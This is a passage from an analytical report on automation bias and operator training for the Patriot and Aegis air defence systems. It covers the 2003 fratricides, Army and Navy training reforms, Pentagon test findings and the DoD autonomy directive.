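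This exercise would be expensive because it needs an expert instructor, someone to play headquarters and a steady supply of new scenarios, whereas a "Go" on a checklist needs only an examiner. Crew drills are also useful, because a crew must be able to set up its radar before it can fight an air battle. Hawley and Mares accept drills for some jobs and object to them only as training for the air battle itself.

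### What the Army built and what it left as advice

The Army's main response was a software release called Post-Deployment Build 6, or PDB-6, written largely to correct problems that had appeared in Iraq. The Army also tried adding a Fire Coordination Center, modelled on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, to the battalion command post. If the idea worked, this larger team would decide when to fire. Hawley took this as the Army's implicit admission that "two people inside a van", the battery's control station, could no longer manage the job.

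The battery that shot down the Tornado had been isolated, so a larger team with a wider picture was a sensible response. It also moved oversight of each firing decision up to battalion level. But the Army was copying the kind of room in which the Vincennes crew had convinced itself that an airliner was an F-14, and extra people help only if some of them check different evidence. Hawley's tests for the new center were whether it gave crews the awareness they needed for more accurate decisions and whether it did so in time.

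Another change addressed the improvised use of launchers on standby. In the Armed Forces Journal in 2011, Hawley describes a feature, Weapon Safe, that requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. It prevents automatic launches as standby did, but without standby's drawbacks. A routine order to bring launchers to ready should no longer release a missile by itself. Requiring consent still does little to ensure good judgment, because an operator who trusts the computer completely will consent every time. In a heavy missile attack, approving each shot would also bring back some of the delay that automatic mode avoids.

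The training advice had less effect. Hawley's team and the air defence school ran a demonstration with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit, using separate training equipment, trial lessons and expert soldiers as instructors. Hawley reports that the training worked well and that the soldiers responded well to it, but gives no figures. Units could acquire the equipment afterwards, but there was little follow-up on deliberate practice, which the team considered the most important part.

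| Change | How far it went |
|---|---|
| PDB-6 software | Built, and tested in 2006 |
| Fire Coordination Center | Set up for the 2006 test; permanent adoption not established |
| Weapon Safe | Added to Patriot by 2011 |
| Scenarios based on the errors of 2003 and others like them | Urged; use by units not established |
| Teaching crews when to doubt and query the computer | Urged; use by units not established |
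| Deliberate practice with expert instructors | Demonstrated with one unit, with little follow-up by 2011 |
| Standards that judge the whole air battle | Urged; adoption not established |
| Much longer preparation for operators | Urged; not achieved by 2011 |

An obvious explanation for this pattern is that the Army had offices and budgets for buying equipment and releasing software, while longer training would have kept soldiers in the same posts for years when it was fighting two wars and constantly moving people between units. Hawley also blames the ordinary personnel system, which would have made it hard to keep a crew together even in peacetime.

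### The 2006 test

An operational test of PDB-6 and the Fire Coordination Center began in the summer of 2006. It ran into early 2007, according to the Pentagon test office's 2007 entry on Patriot, *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. The test unit had trained since the autumn of 2005, first on the new equipment and then as a unit. Hawley's team, which evaluated human performance for the Army, watched the training and was alarmed.

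The unit was completing its training events on schedule, but its soldiers and crews were not reaching the required performance. Hawley faults the training for focusing too much on getting through events and too little on fighting the air battle, and for weak standards, unsuitable methods and poor feedback. His team had identified most of these problems in its March 2006 training report, while the unit was still preparing. The same kinds of training were still in use a few months later.

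In the test, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft. Hawley writes that these fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent". The system dropped tracks or matched them wrongly, and units lost their network connections. He does not say how many fratricides occurred or how many friendly aircraft flew in the scenarios, so it is impossible to calculate a rate or compare it with 2003.

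The test also had too few simulators. A year earlier, the test office, DOT&E, had written in *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* that judging Patriot at battalion level required simulators that connect to the real equipment and load it with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. The office asked for one or two more as soon as possible. Only one was available for the test, and DOT&E concluded that the Army could not robustly evaluate a battalion until it had a second. The test was therefore weakest on the Fire Coordination Center, a battalion-level change and the reform that most needed testing.

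Poor training also made test results harder to interpret, because when crews struggle in a test, it is unclear whether the fault lies with the system, the crews or both. Test staff responded to the crews' difficulties by rewriting or restricting events, which made the test easier to finish but less informative. Hawley compares this to what GAO calls a "hollow test", which meets the requirement to hold a test but adds little knowledge.

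A fair trial of the reforms would have varied the equipment and the training separately. By the end of 2006 the Army had results for only half of the combinations, and these came from very different settings:

| Equipment | Ordinary Patriot training | Training to the team's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 software and command posts | Iraq: two fratricides in eleven engagements | Not tried |
| PDB-6 and the Fire Coordination Center | 2006 test: fratricides recurred | Not tried |

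The test showed that new software and a new command post did not end fratricide, even in simulation, when crews were prepared in the usual way. The Army Evaluation Center similarly found that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley and Mares wrote their practical guide partly because the crews' preparation had gone so badly. The crews never received expert training, so the test can't show that such training fails. It also can't show that PDB-6 was no better than the old software, since nobody ran the old software through the same scenarios.

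Most of this account comes from Hawley, who was judging how well the Army had followed his own advice. The Evaluation Center's finding and the test office's complaint about simulators give him some independent support. His claim that fratricides were frequent in the test rests mainly on his own report.

According to Hawley, the request to release PDB-6 to units conditionally mostly left out the human performance problems. His team had come under heavy pressure to support the release and was promised that the Army would fix the problems later. The Army could enforce such a promise for equipment, because a program manager had to produce a repair plan and the Army's independent evaluator tracked his progress. But the evaluator decided it had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands that trained the crews.

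## Patriot training, test results and the Pentagon's autonomy directive, 2007 to 2026

After 2007 the Army kept releasing new versions of Patriot's software and testing them with soldiers at the consoles. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, covered Patriot in its annual reports, a rare long-running public source on how well the Army prepared its crews. There is little evidence of the new training methods beyond the demonstration with one Patriot unit, and in 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army had still not put the recommended approaches into practice.

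### Four tests and one complaint

| Annual report | Finding on training |
|---|---|
| DOT&E, 2007 | For some tasks, PDB-6 required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided |
| DOT&E, 2011 | "Improve Patriot training" was still open from earlier years |
| DOT&E, 2013 | Training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements" |
| DOT&E, 2014 | Still inadequate, with no money to fix it |
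| DOT&E, 2015 | Same finding, with a warning that it could harm the next version, PDB-8 |
| DOT&E, 2016 | Same finding and warning |
| DOT&E, 2017 | Still inadequate in the PDB-8 test |
| DOT&E, 2018 | Results of the PDB-8 test went into a classified report |

The complaint goes back in substance to the 2006 test of PDB-6. In 2013 DOT&E applied its harsher wording to that test and to the tests of PDB-6.5 and PDB-7. The entries for 2014 to 2016 mostly repeated the PDB-7 result, but the PDB-8 test was a new trial and led to the same finding. That finding last appeared publicly in the 2017 report. DOT&E issued its classified report in April 2018, and it is unclear whether crews have done better since.

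DOT&E did not publish what the crews got wrong. Inadequate training for complex engagements could produce crews that trust the computer too much, trust it too little, or are slow. Hawley gave a partial answer in 2017, when he wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of software upgrades, especially when a test departed from its script and operators met something they had not trained for.

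The PDB-7 test, from May 2012 to January 2013, may have made the crews look worse than usual. The Army had moved many of the unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy. DOT&E said this aggravated the problem and asked for future test units with a more typical mix of skill. But such transfers were normal Army practice, and a unit in that condition might have had to fight.

By 2013 the Army had dealt with 14 of DOT&E's 21 open recommendations on Patriot. The seven that remained included training and a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target, which DOT&E wanted to check the models and simulations. The Army had still not flown that test ten years after Patriot mistook a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. DOT&E also asked for target launches without advance notice. GAO's auditors had similarly complained in 1988 that Aegis crews knew when their targets were coming.

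The 2014 entry contains the closest thing to an Army answer. DOT&E wrote that money to fix training was not available and that management had decided to "accept the risk to the operational test assessment". That description is too narrow, since aircrews flying near a Patriot battery also bore the risk. Managers' tolerance of the problem is easier to understand given how well the missiles were performing. In the five flight tests of 2013, Patriot hit four ballistic missile targets and three cruise missile targets, but those successes are little evidence of whether a crew would notice a false alarm.

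### Who sat at the consoles

*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes how the Army prepared crews from about 2014 to 2016. Graves was a psychologist at the Army Research Institute, and his co-authors worked for the contractor Northrop Grumman. The three interviewed 25 trainers and leaders at the air defence school and 30 in operational units, and watched crews train.

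A battery's control station has a crew of three. The tactical control officer runs the crew and usually makes the firing decision, a tactical control assistant helps, and a third soldier handles communications. Enlisted operators took a 20-week course, one week longer than in 2006. Warrant officers, technical specialists whom the Army selects from experienced sergeants, took 35 weeks and had to score at least 80% on every exam. New lieutenants took a little over 18 weeks, and only a fraction of that covered Patriot, because most of them would serve in other units. Yet the tactical control officers the researchers observed were all lieutenants, so the people who usually decided whether to fire had taken the shortest course.

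Under the Army's gunnery rules, each battery needed at least two certified crews, and a crew had to complete Table VIII, the so-called learner's permit, before a real mission. Sergeants normally fill the assistant's seat, but Graves and colleagues mostly saw lower-ranking soldiers there, including one private. Batteries had no official post for a trainer, so someone took on the job as an extra duty, often with little preparation.

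Turnover was also high. Twenty soldiers from one brigade had spent an average of 14.6 months in their current jobs, and 11 of them had spent six months or less. Shephard Media's *Patriot maintenance delays hindering US Army training* reports that GAO told Congress slow maintenance was also cutting into training, while over half the Patriot force was deployed, stationed forward or preparing to deploy. It is unclear whether the Army has since lengthened its courses or kept soldiers in these jobs longer.

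Before a unit went overseas, a team of outside experts put it through three or four simulated air battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes and ending in a debriefing. The evaluators modelled the battles on the unit's actual mission and added surprises, so the Army had moved some way from the training of 2003. But the researchers found that crews had to make a decision beyond choosing what to do first only once or twice a day. Crews that did badly repeated the same battle, or one much like it, to get it right but not necessarily to understand why it was right.

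Restrictive rules of engagement further reduced crews' practice in using judgment, because a crew that must ask permission to fire is following a procedure. The Air Force's rule after the 2003 shootdowns protected aircraft from crews' misjudgments, but it may also have given crews less reason to develop their judgment.

### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

The researchers' remedy was a program for an ordinary computer that presented many decisions in a short time. They asked 26 experienced Patriot soldiers and instructors which situations force a crew to think, and chose nine. These included a wrong classification that the crew must correct, an anti-radiation missile launch, a swarm attack and an equipment fault mid-battle.

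The program is set in an invented war in the southeastern United States, against Cold War-era weapons, so that it can remain unclassified. The soldier sees still pictures of a radar display and a page of data under five headings: mission, enemy, terrain and weather, troops and equipment, and time. He chooses or ranks his actions and then marks the facts that influenced him. The five modules get progressively harder. In the early ones he gets feedback after each decision. In the last three he may have to make several decisions before getting feedback, and bad choices lead him into worse situations.

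Experts disagree about many of these problems, so the program scores how closely a soldier's ranking matches the consensus of four Patriot specialists. For example, a soldier might have to rank the best three of five actions, with any action he leaves out counted as a 4. The experts rank A first, C second and E third. A soldier who ranks A first, C second and D third differs from them by one place on D and one on E. The program squares the differences and adds them, which gives 2. A soldier who picks the same three actions as the experts but swaps A and E differs by two places on each and gets 8. The worst possible total in this example is 26, so the first soldier's score is 8% of the worst and the second's is 31%. The program labels the first "similar" to the experts and the second "related". It labels scores of 50% or more "dissimilar".

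In the trial, 20 soldiers of the 108th Air Defense Artillery Brigade at Fort Bragg worked through all five modules in one session, taking 2 hours and 13 minutes on average. Thirteen were tactical control assistants and four were warrant officers. No lieutenants took part, although the researchers had designed the program for new tactical control officers as well as assistants. The researchers used no control group and did not test the soldiers' skill before and after the training. Average scores were 76% in the first module, 64% in the second, and 53%, 42% and 48% in the last three. Because the problems got harder, the scores don't show whether anyone learned.

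The evidence of learning comes from the soldiers' own ratings, from 0 to 7, of their skills before and after the session. The table shows five of the eleven skills. The last column is the probability of a change at least this large if the training had made no difference.

| Skill | Before | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting work and task priorities | 3.94 | 4.89 | 0.009 |
| Anticipating the intent of a track or hostile formation | 4.44 | 5.22 | 0.02 |
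| Anticipating the launch of anti-radiation and other air-launched missiles | 4.78 | 5.33 | 0.037 |
| Countering a wrong track classification | 3.72 | 4.33 | 0.05 |
| Countering a coordinated attack on one's own battery | 3.00 | 3.50 | 0.08 |

All eleven ratings rose, and Graves and colleagues counted six of the gains as statistically significant. But making eleven comparisons increases the likelihood that at least one gain will appear significant by chance. The strictest common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, giving about 0.0045, and none of the gains meets it. That correction is probably too strict here, because the skills overlap. The ratings may also have risen because people who have just spent two hours on a course tend to say that they learned something.

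The skill most relevant to the lesson of 2003, countering a wrong classification, rose by 0.6 and narrowly missed the threshold. The soldiers may have had little practice at it. The researchers describe the trial's 15 problems by subjects such as attacking aircraft, incoming missiles, unidentified tracks and repairs, and no description mentions a wrong classification. The program also collects the data so that the soldier can concentrate on interpreting it, which means he doesn't practise deciding what to ask, or whom, as the crew that shot down the Tornado would have needed to.

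Some soldiers argued with the experts' answers, and others said their own battery's procedures called for something different. Graves and colleagues thought such arguments could be useful with an instructor present, and recommended spreading the modules over several sessions. They gave copies to the air defence school and several commands, but said they could not claim the program had improved decisions in real operations. It is unclear how many units have used it since.

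One result from the trial suggests that ordinary training had improved. Before the session, 14 of the 20 soldiers said their Patriot training had often or always required them to deal with wrong classifications, while six said it had never or only occasionally done so. The Army had not warned crews in 2003 about wrong classifications. However, the researchers had not watched this brigade train, and they had seen little practice in critical thinking elsewhere.

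### What the soldiers worried about

For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators, and asked each to rank eight problems by how much they could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average rank, at 6.9. Automation bias had the second lowest, at 3.0, and having to do two jobs at once had the lowest, at 2.8.

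Most of the soldiers said the Army had stressed the consequences of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply go along with the computer. Their answers may mean that the reforms worked, but people who had learned the right answer and never faced a convincing false alarm would be expected to say the same. The researchers noticed that warrant officers, who tend to know the system best, seemed more worried about automation bias than others, but the groups were too small to compare statistically.

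The top and bottom items in the ranking are also closely related. Interviewees pointed out that an operator who doesn't understand how a fault affects the radar can't tell when a classification is doubtful. He may think about a wrong classification and still accept it, because he has no grounds to object. Teaching him how the system fails might help, though telling him not to trust it blindly would do little.

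Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes to training:

- Measure the skills of supervising the system directly, as well as whether the crew hit the missile or spared the aircraft.
- Teach operators why the system does what it does, including its limits.
- Give them an early mental model of how the crew, the system and the chain of command fit together.
- Let them discuss scenarios away from the consoles and trace the later effects of each action.
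- Teach crews the teamwork methods that airlines use before they start repeated exercises.
- Show which data and messages build an accurate picture of the battle, and where they come from.
- Train crew members in one another's jobs before they deploy.

The researchers did not test any of these, and no later trial is known. Several resemble advice that Hawley and his colleagues gave in 2006 and 2007, which suggests the Army had not widely followed it. The first may be the most useful for calibrated trust, because results alone don't show whether a crew checked the computer's answer.

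None of the seven deals directly with vigilance, although the researchers listed it among the six key skills. Operators on deployment typically work 12 to 24 hours at a stretch, and crews rarely do such long watches in training. More experienced soldiers said that operators rely more on the machine as their attention fades.

### Hawley's verdict in 2017

General Vane had raised this problem in the e-mail that started the Army Research Laboratory's study, describing a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". By 2017 Hawley doubted that the problem had a good solution.

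He credited the Army with several changes. He thought the most important was that it now accepted that Patriot is not always right. The Army had also added oversight to the decisions that lead to a launch. Trainees worked through incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught them how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification.

But the Army added most of this to old courses without making training substantially longer. Soldiers still did not stay in the control station long enough to become truly proficient, and Hawley blamed routine personnel practices for much of that.

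He set three conditions for using such a system prudently. Users must accept that it can fail, and build trust in it gradually as they learn from experience when to rely on it and when to look more closely. He thought the Army had come furthest on this condition, at least in principle. Crews also need expertise, which takes time and practice on hard cases. He judged that the Army had partly corrected its reliance on rote drills but had "a long way to go" on the length, methods and standards of training.

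Hawley's remaining condition was that designers try prototypes with expert operators and revise the requirements as they learned. The Pentagon usually fixes detailed requirements at the start and leaves most serious evaluation until the design is nearly finished, when a tester who finds that people can't supervise the system has little chance of changing it. He saw the same fault in the programmes meant to succeed Patriot.

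He also looked at organisations that manage dangerous work well, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Their members stay wary and catch small errors before they grow. He wrote that Patriot units fell short of this standard, and that several of the organisations that meet it have had to build their own culture, often at odds with the larger institution around them.

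Even a crew that met all these conditions would have the human weaknesses Hawley had warned about in the 1990s. He wrote that it is, in many respects, unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He also wrote that Patriot is in effect fully automated when its crew is poorly trained, but admitted he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this job. He expected more accidents like those of 2003, because the technology still needs people to step in at critical moments and people are poorly suited to doing so.

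This seems to conflict with his call for more expertise, because longer courses look like a waste if people can't do the job. His position makes sense if training reduces accidents without eliminating them, and he never claimed more than that. He also wanted to keep automation, which he still thought necessary against a mass missile attack.

### Whether better training, displays or software could solve it

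Hawley may have been too pessimistic. The Army never gave crews the long, expert-led training he recommended, so 14 years of poor results are weak evidence of what such training could do. His own examples of carrier decks and control centres show that people can stay alert to rare failures for years when an institution puts enough into it. But controllers and deck crews handle real traffic all day, while Patriot crews mostly wait.

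Better displays could reduce the need for vigilance by calling the crew's attention to a doubtful track and showing the evidence on both sides, as the Navy's prototype display did in the 1990s. Hawley's main criticism of automatic mode, that it gives operators too few chances to influence an engagement, describes a design fault that designers can change. He also thought his profession could predict the kinds of errors a design would cause, but not their number or timing.

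The strongest argument is for better software. The earlier illustration based on Iraq had 4.1 false alarms. A crew that rejected none of them would be expected to make 4.1 wrongful launches, and a crew that rejected half would make about two. Cutting that to 0.41 would require the crew to reject 90% of the false alarms. Software that made a tenth as many errors would achieve the same result even if the crew rejected none, without adding any delay during an attack.

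Hawley warned that a long run of success makes operators complacent, so better software might make crews less vigilant. But even if the crew in this example went from rejecting half of the false alarms to rejecting none, cutting the false alarms to 0.41 would reduce expected wrongful launches from about two to 0.41. The stronger objection is that developers can only remove errors they know about. Narrower criteria might have spared the Tornado but not the Hornet, and they can also let a real missile through.

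Patriot is better suited to this kind of repair than some newer systems. In an April 2026 policy paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, notes that Patriot and Aegis run on fixed rules, so engineers can trace why the software made a mistake. Mistakes are harder to trace in systems that learn from data, and hard to predict when conditions differ from those in the data. The argument that software can solve the problem would be weaker for these systems.

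### Directive 3000.09

In November 2012, while the Army was testing PDB-7, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its general policy on autonomy in weapons. It reissued the directive in January 2023, keeping the main requirements and adding references to its ethical principles for AI. The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also sets supporting requirements that closely match the reforms urged for Patriot.

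| Requirement in the directive | Patriot's record |
|---|---|
| Train operators and commanders in what the system's autonomy can and can't do under realistic conditions | DOT&E judged training inadequate for complex engagements in all four tests from PDB-6 to PDB-8 |
| Write doctrine and procedures, and review them periodically | DOT&E found that the Army had not examined its procedures thoroughly before the PDB-7 test, and that some of them reduced performance |
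| Give trained operators an understandable interface, feedback on the system's status and clear ways to switch functions on and off | In 2003 an order to ready the launchers set off an automatic launch; the Army later added Weapon Safe |
| Test realistically, and test again after changes | The Army tested successive versions, but in 2013 DOT&E still wanted unannounced targets and exercises with many types of aircraft |

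The directive requires a special review by senior officials before the Pentagon develops or fields certain autonomous weapons. It exempts from this review weapons that defend occupied sites against sudden or overwhelming attacks under human supervision, and Patriot in automatic mode seems to qualify. The training and testing requirements would still apply. Yet two years after the directive, managers accepted inadequate Patriot training for lack of money. It is not known whether anyone cited the directive against that decision.

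Little documented evidence links the directive to Patriot. Paul Scharre, who played a leading role in the Pentagon's policy on autonomous systems between 2008 and 2013, wrote the preface to Hawley's 2017 paper and called the lessons of Patriot vital. This shows that he saw the connection by 2017, but not that the shootdowns shaped the 2012 directive. Hawley compared the directive with an older legal requirement for "positive human control" over automated air defences. He complained that nobody had clearly defined that phrase, and that in practice a "warm body" at the controls was enough to satisfy it. The statute, as he quotes it, covers strategic defences that attack ballistic missiles early in flight, whereas Patriot attacks them near the end.

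The directive is department policy, so a secretary can rewrite it without Congress. I could not establish whether it changed during 2026, but there is clearly pressure to move faster. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth has called for the military to adopt AI at "wartime speed". The group argues that supervision tends to become rubber-stamping under time pressure, and it wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks.

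Its proposal would let commanders waive the rule and would exempt defensive systems that have too little time to follow it, probably including Patriot when it is used against ballistic missiles. Five seconds would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the crew's training had not prepared them to use the time to question the symbol on their screen.

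## The Navy from 2001 to 2023: training cut and rebuilt, and rules written for the machine

By 1999 the Navy, unlike the Army, had put some of its researchers' main training methods into regular use, with a new simulator for future department heads and a debriefing method for ships. But over the next ten years it cut junior officers' schooling and shrank the crews that might have taught them on board.

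### Six discs instead of six months

Until 2003, new surface warfare officers, who learn to drive ships and use them in combat, spent six months at the Surface Warfare Officers School before joining a ship. According to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010), instructors taught navigation, ship handling and engineering using simulators and small patrol craft, and gave classified lessons on American and enemy radars and weapons. In January 2003 the Navy replaced the course with six computer discs, which officers completed after they reported to their ships. They later spent three weeks at the school before going back to sea to be tested for qualification.

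Navy officials told the auditors that the change saved about $50 million a year. The Navy had measured the cost and length of the new training, but not how well its graduates did their jobs. Leaders on 11 ships said that people taught by computer arrived needing more training on the job, and that smaller crews had fewer people to give it.

CNA, a research organisation that advises the Navy, found no evidence that computer-based training in the Navy's schools had done harm, but the Navy didn't measure job performance, so there would be little evidence either way. CNA was more worried about training at sea, where sailors might lack computers, internet access and experienced supervisors. Junior officers used their training discs at sea, so this concern is more relevant to them than the finding about schools.

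Between 2001 and 2009 the average enlisted crew fell from 342 to 291 on cruisers and from 290 to 240 on destroyers. Some of the cuts followed trials on two ships, in which the Navy studied the work and combined several watch positions into one. Others came only from changed assumptions. In 2002 the Navy raised its standard working week from 67 hours to 70 and cut its allowance for fatigue and delay from 20% to between 2% and 8%. Under the old standards, 1,000 hours of weekly work became 1,200 with the allowance, which required about 18 sailors at 67 hours each. Under the new standards, with a 5% allowance, the same work became 1,050 hours and required 15 sailors at 70 hours each. Officials told GAO that they had changed the standards to bring the stated crew requirement down to the number of funded posts.

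The switch to discs does not show that the Navy abandoned the lessons of Vincennes, because the discs replaced a course for new officers and the simulator from the 1990s belonged to a later one. It is unclear how long the simulator stayed in use. But an officer who doesn't know a radar's limits can't tell when to doubt it, and it is unclear whether the discs covered what the classified lessons had taught. If they didn't, junior officers learned it from whoever happened to be aboard.

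### A radar in decline

In February 2010, a panel led by retired Vice Admiral Phillip Balisle completed a review of the surface fleet. The panel concluded that readiness was well below the level needed for reliable, sustained operations at sea, according to the opening statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. U.S. Fleet Forces' *Fleet Readiness Review Panel* (2011) said that the review had "very candidly" identified the causes of the fleet's problems.

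The decline also affected Aegis. CDR Salamander (2010), a naval blog, reposted press coverage that quoted the panel as saying that the "manpower, parts, training and performance" of SPY, the main Aegis radar, "are in decline". The panel noted that SPY had historically been the Navy's best supported system, so less important equipment could well be in worse condition. Military Periscope (2010), summarising the Navy Times, listed poor training among the causes of the decline, along with bureaucracy and a culture of resignation.

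A radar deserves less trust as it deteriorates. Officers used to a well-maintained set will overtrust a worn one unless someone tells them what it now misses, and officers used to a faulty set may keep doubting it after it is repaired. It is unclear how quickly the Navy recovered. GAO found that inspection results improved slightly between 2010 and March 2012, while crews reported more equipment failures. The increase could mean that more equipment failed or that crews became more willing to report failures.

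### Rebuilding tactics and ship handling

In 2015 the Navy created the Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center. It trains selected officers as tactics instructors, who then teach crews, and it runs advanced exercises at sea for ships preparing to deploy. Crews also practise ashore in simulators that reproduce the combat information center. In principle, this gives ships the dedicated trainers that Patriot batteries lacked.

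The exercises follow a cycle of planning, briefing, executing and debriefing, which resembles Team Dimensional Training, the Navy's self-correction method of the 1990s. But fighter squadrons have long debriefed in a similar way, so the resemblance doesn't show that the older method survived. If the instructor tells the crew what it did wrong, the debrief also lacks the self-correction that was central to the older method.

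Each sailor in an Aegis crew first demonstrates the minimum knowledge and skill for a watch position. Waterfront training groups then assess the ship before it earns certification in its various missions. In 2010 the Navy revised these certifications to be stricter and to fit a shorter training period. CNA, however, reported that the training groups' staffing had gradually fallen and that their staff felt less able to meet requests.

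A certificate in air defence is good evidence that a crew can do the standard tasks. It is unclear whether assessors or shore simulators also confront crews with false tracks or wrong spoken reports. A simulator can copy every console exactly and still feed the consoles data that are always clean and consistent.

The better documented reforms concern ship handling. In 2017 the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain collided with merchant ships, killing 17 sailors. Military.com's *Navy: Training for Surface Warfare Officers Is Failing Them at Sea* (2017) reported that a Navy review found no system for tracking surface officers' proficiency, or even their time on watch. In 2010 the Navy had been testing a record of this kind, modelled on a pilot's logbook, aboard three ships. The Maritime Executive's *US Navy Releases Fleetwide Readiness Review* reported that the reviewers blamed shortened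 officer courses, the longer working week and smaller crews, much as the Balisle panel had.

The U.S. Navy's *Surface Force Readiness Reforms* lists the changes that followed, including a new qualification instruction for surface officers in July 2018 and competency checks for bridge watchstanders. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2019) reported plans to triple new officers' initial hours of ship-driving training by 2021, and called on the Navy to evaluate whether the changes worked. Three months later Vice Admiral Richard Brown, who commanded the surface force, told Congress in *Unit Readiness in the Pacific Fleet* (Brown, 2020) that the Navy's response had left it "manned, trained, and equipped for success". Brown was vouching for his own command, and he was speaking about readiness in general. More hours of training on the bridge are little evidence of how well the crew judges air tracks in the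 room below.

### Rules that a crew writes in advance

Patriot's programmers wrote the criteria that led the system to classify a Tornado as a missile, but an Aegis ship's crew writes many of the criteria itself, in if-then rules called doctrine statements. If a track has certain features, the computer takes a certain action. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery 2019), a Naval War College paper by a Navy commander, lists the features a rule can use, including the track's position, height, speed, course, assigned identity and IFF reply, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. Crews write the rules before a deployment, using what the Navy knows about threats in the region, and should revise them when the ship moves elsewhere.

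*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the main kinds of rules. One sends IFF challenges automatically within a chosen area, one assigns identities, and one removes tracks that look like clutter. Under a rule called Auto SM, the computer picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew, who decide whether to fire. Under Auto-Special, the computer fires unless someone stops it.

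Suppose a destroyer is passing a hostile coast that has both missile batteries and a busy airport. The captain approves four rules, with numbers invented for this example:

1. Challenge every aircraft within 60 miles by IFF.
2. Label a track friendly if it is on the airliners' route, above 10,000 feet, and answers with a civil code.
3. Alert the crew to any track within 30 miles that is heading for the ship and has no friendly label.
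4. Fire at any track that comes from the batteries' direction, below 200 feet and faster than 500 knots, heading for the ship.

| Track heading for the ship, 20 miles away | Rules that apply | Who decides whether to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner climbing through 12,000 feet, civil reply | 1, 2 | The crew, with no alert |
| Unknown aircraft at 5,000 feet, no reply | 1, 3 | The crew, after an alert |
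| Friendly jet at 18,000 feet, transponder dead | 1, 3 | The crew, after an alert |
| Object at 50 feet and 550 knots from the batteries' direction | 1, 3, 4 | The computer, unless someone stops it |

The captain has handed the decision to the machine only for the last kind of track, which people are slowest to respond to and which is least likely to be a friendly aircraft. He still has to keep friendly jets from flying low and fast out of that sector, because the fourth rule would treat them as missiles. Once the ship is clear of the batteries, he can switch that rule off and keep the others.

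Patriot gives its crew coarser choices. The crew can set identification and engagement separately, but in 2003 it could choose only how the battery would respond to a missile, not the criteria for classifying a target as one. The RAF's board wanted those criteria fitted to the local threat, which is roughly what a doctrine statement lets a ship's crew do for its own patrol.

### Why captains keep the key turned off

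With doctrine statements, crews do some of the programmer's work, and they can get it wrong. Two sensible rules can also combine badly. If one rule labels as hostile any track from the coast that doesn't answer IFF, and another fires at any hostile track within ten miles, together they could launch a missile at an airliner with a dead transponder. The Persian Gulf had about 1,000 airline flights a week in 1988. If one in 1,000 had been silent and passed that close, the two rules would have fired at an airliner about once a week. Ten rules that can each be on or off allow 1,024 combinations, far more than a crew can rehearse.

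Montgomery reports that Aegis operators lack confidence in letting the system fire on its own, partly because they don't understand how the statements interact. Her paper credits this to an interview with only one officer, Commander Joe McGettigan, though he was well placed to know because he had taught air defence at the Surface Warfare Officers School from 2016 to 2018.

Operators also know that the radar can show false contacts or miss real ones in turbulent air or near a cluttered coast. The Navy classifies the error rate, so outsiders can't check whether operators' doubts are justified. According to an essay on CIMSEC, a naval affairs site, the Aegis programme began funding models of how the atmosphere affects radar in 1982, but key tools for crews didn't reach the fleet in time. Such tools could let a crew limit its doubts to days when atmospheric conditions make the radar less reliable.

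Navy crews write the system's rules to keep a person between detection and launch, and a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch can disable the missile launchers. According to Montgomery, officers regard the decision to use lethal force as the captain's own.

In principle, the switch poses the same danger as Patriot's standby setting did in 2003, because turning the key while an automatic firing rule is active could release a missile. But the officers who set the rules and the one who turns the key work on the same ship, usually in the same room, so they are less likely to lose track of the settings.

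Montgomery thinks the Navy's caution has become dangerous. Her paper opens with a fictional attack in the South China Sea, in which a destroyer with its key turned off is hit before its crew can respond. The story isn't evidence about real crews, but they could have very little time to respond. A radar 15 metres above the water has a horizon of about 29 kilometres for a missile flying at 10 metres, using the usual approximation, 4.12 × (√15 + √10). A missile travelling at three times the speed of sound covers that distance in under 30 seconds.

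Whether the Navy's habit of holding fire amounts to undertrust depends on the ship's situation. On an ordinary peacetime patrol, with almost no enemy missiles about, holding fire is the right response to nearly every alarm, but it could sink the ship on the first day of a war. Rules that can be switched on piece by piece should let a captain adjust between peace and war, provided he sees the change coming and his crew understands what each rule does.

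### The Georgetown comparison

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that organisations can create automation bias in their people. They write that the two systems do much the same things, but the Army leaned "towards the system" and the Navy "towards the human". They cite the Army's rote drills and a 2002 manual that made automatic mode the default for Patriot crews in combat. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do it by hand even when the computer is set to do it automatically.

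The Patriot half of the argument is well supported, although much of the evidence comes from Hawley and the inquiries he drew on, and the Navy half has less support. The main evidence of what the Navy taught is a training manual from September 1991. It can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned three years earlier, though Kahn and colleagues present that shootdown as a failure by people trained to be sceptical. It also can't show what crews learned after the cuts of 2003 or the rebuilding from 2015.

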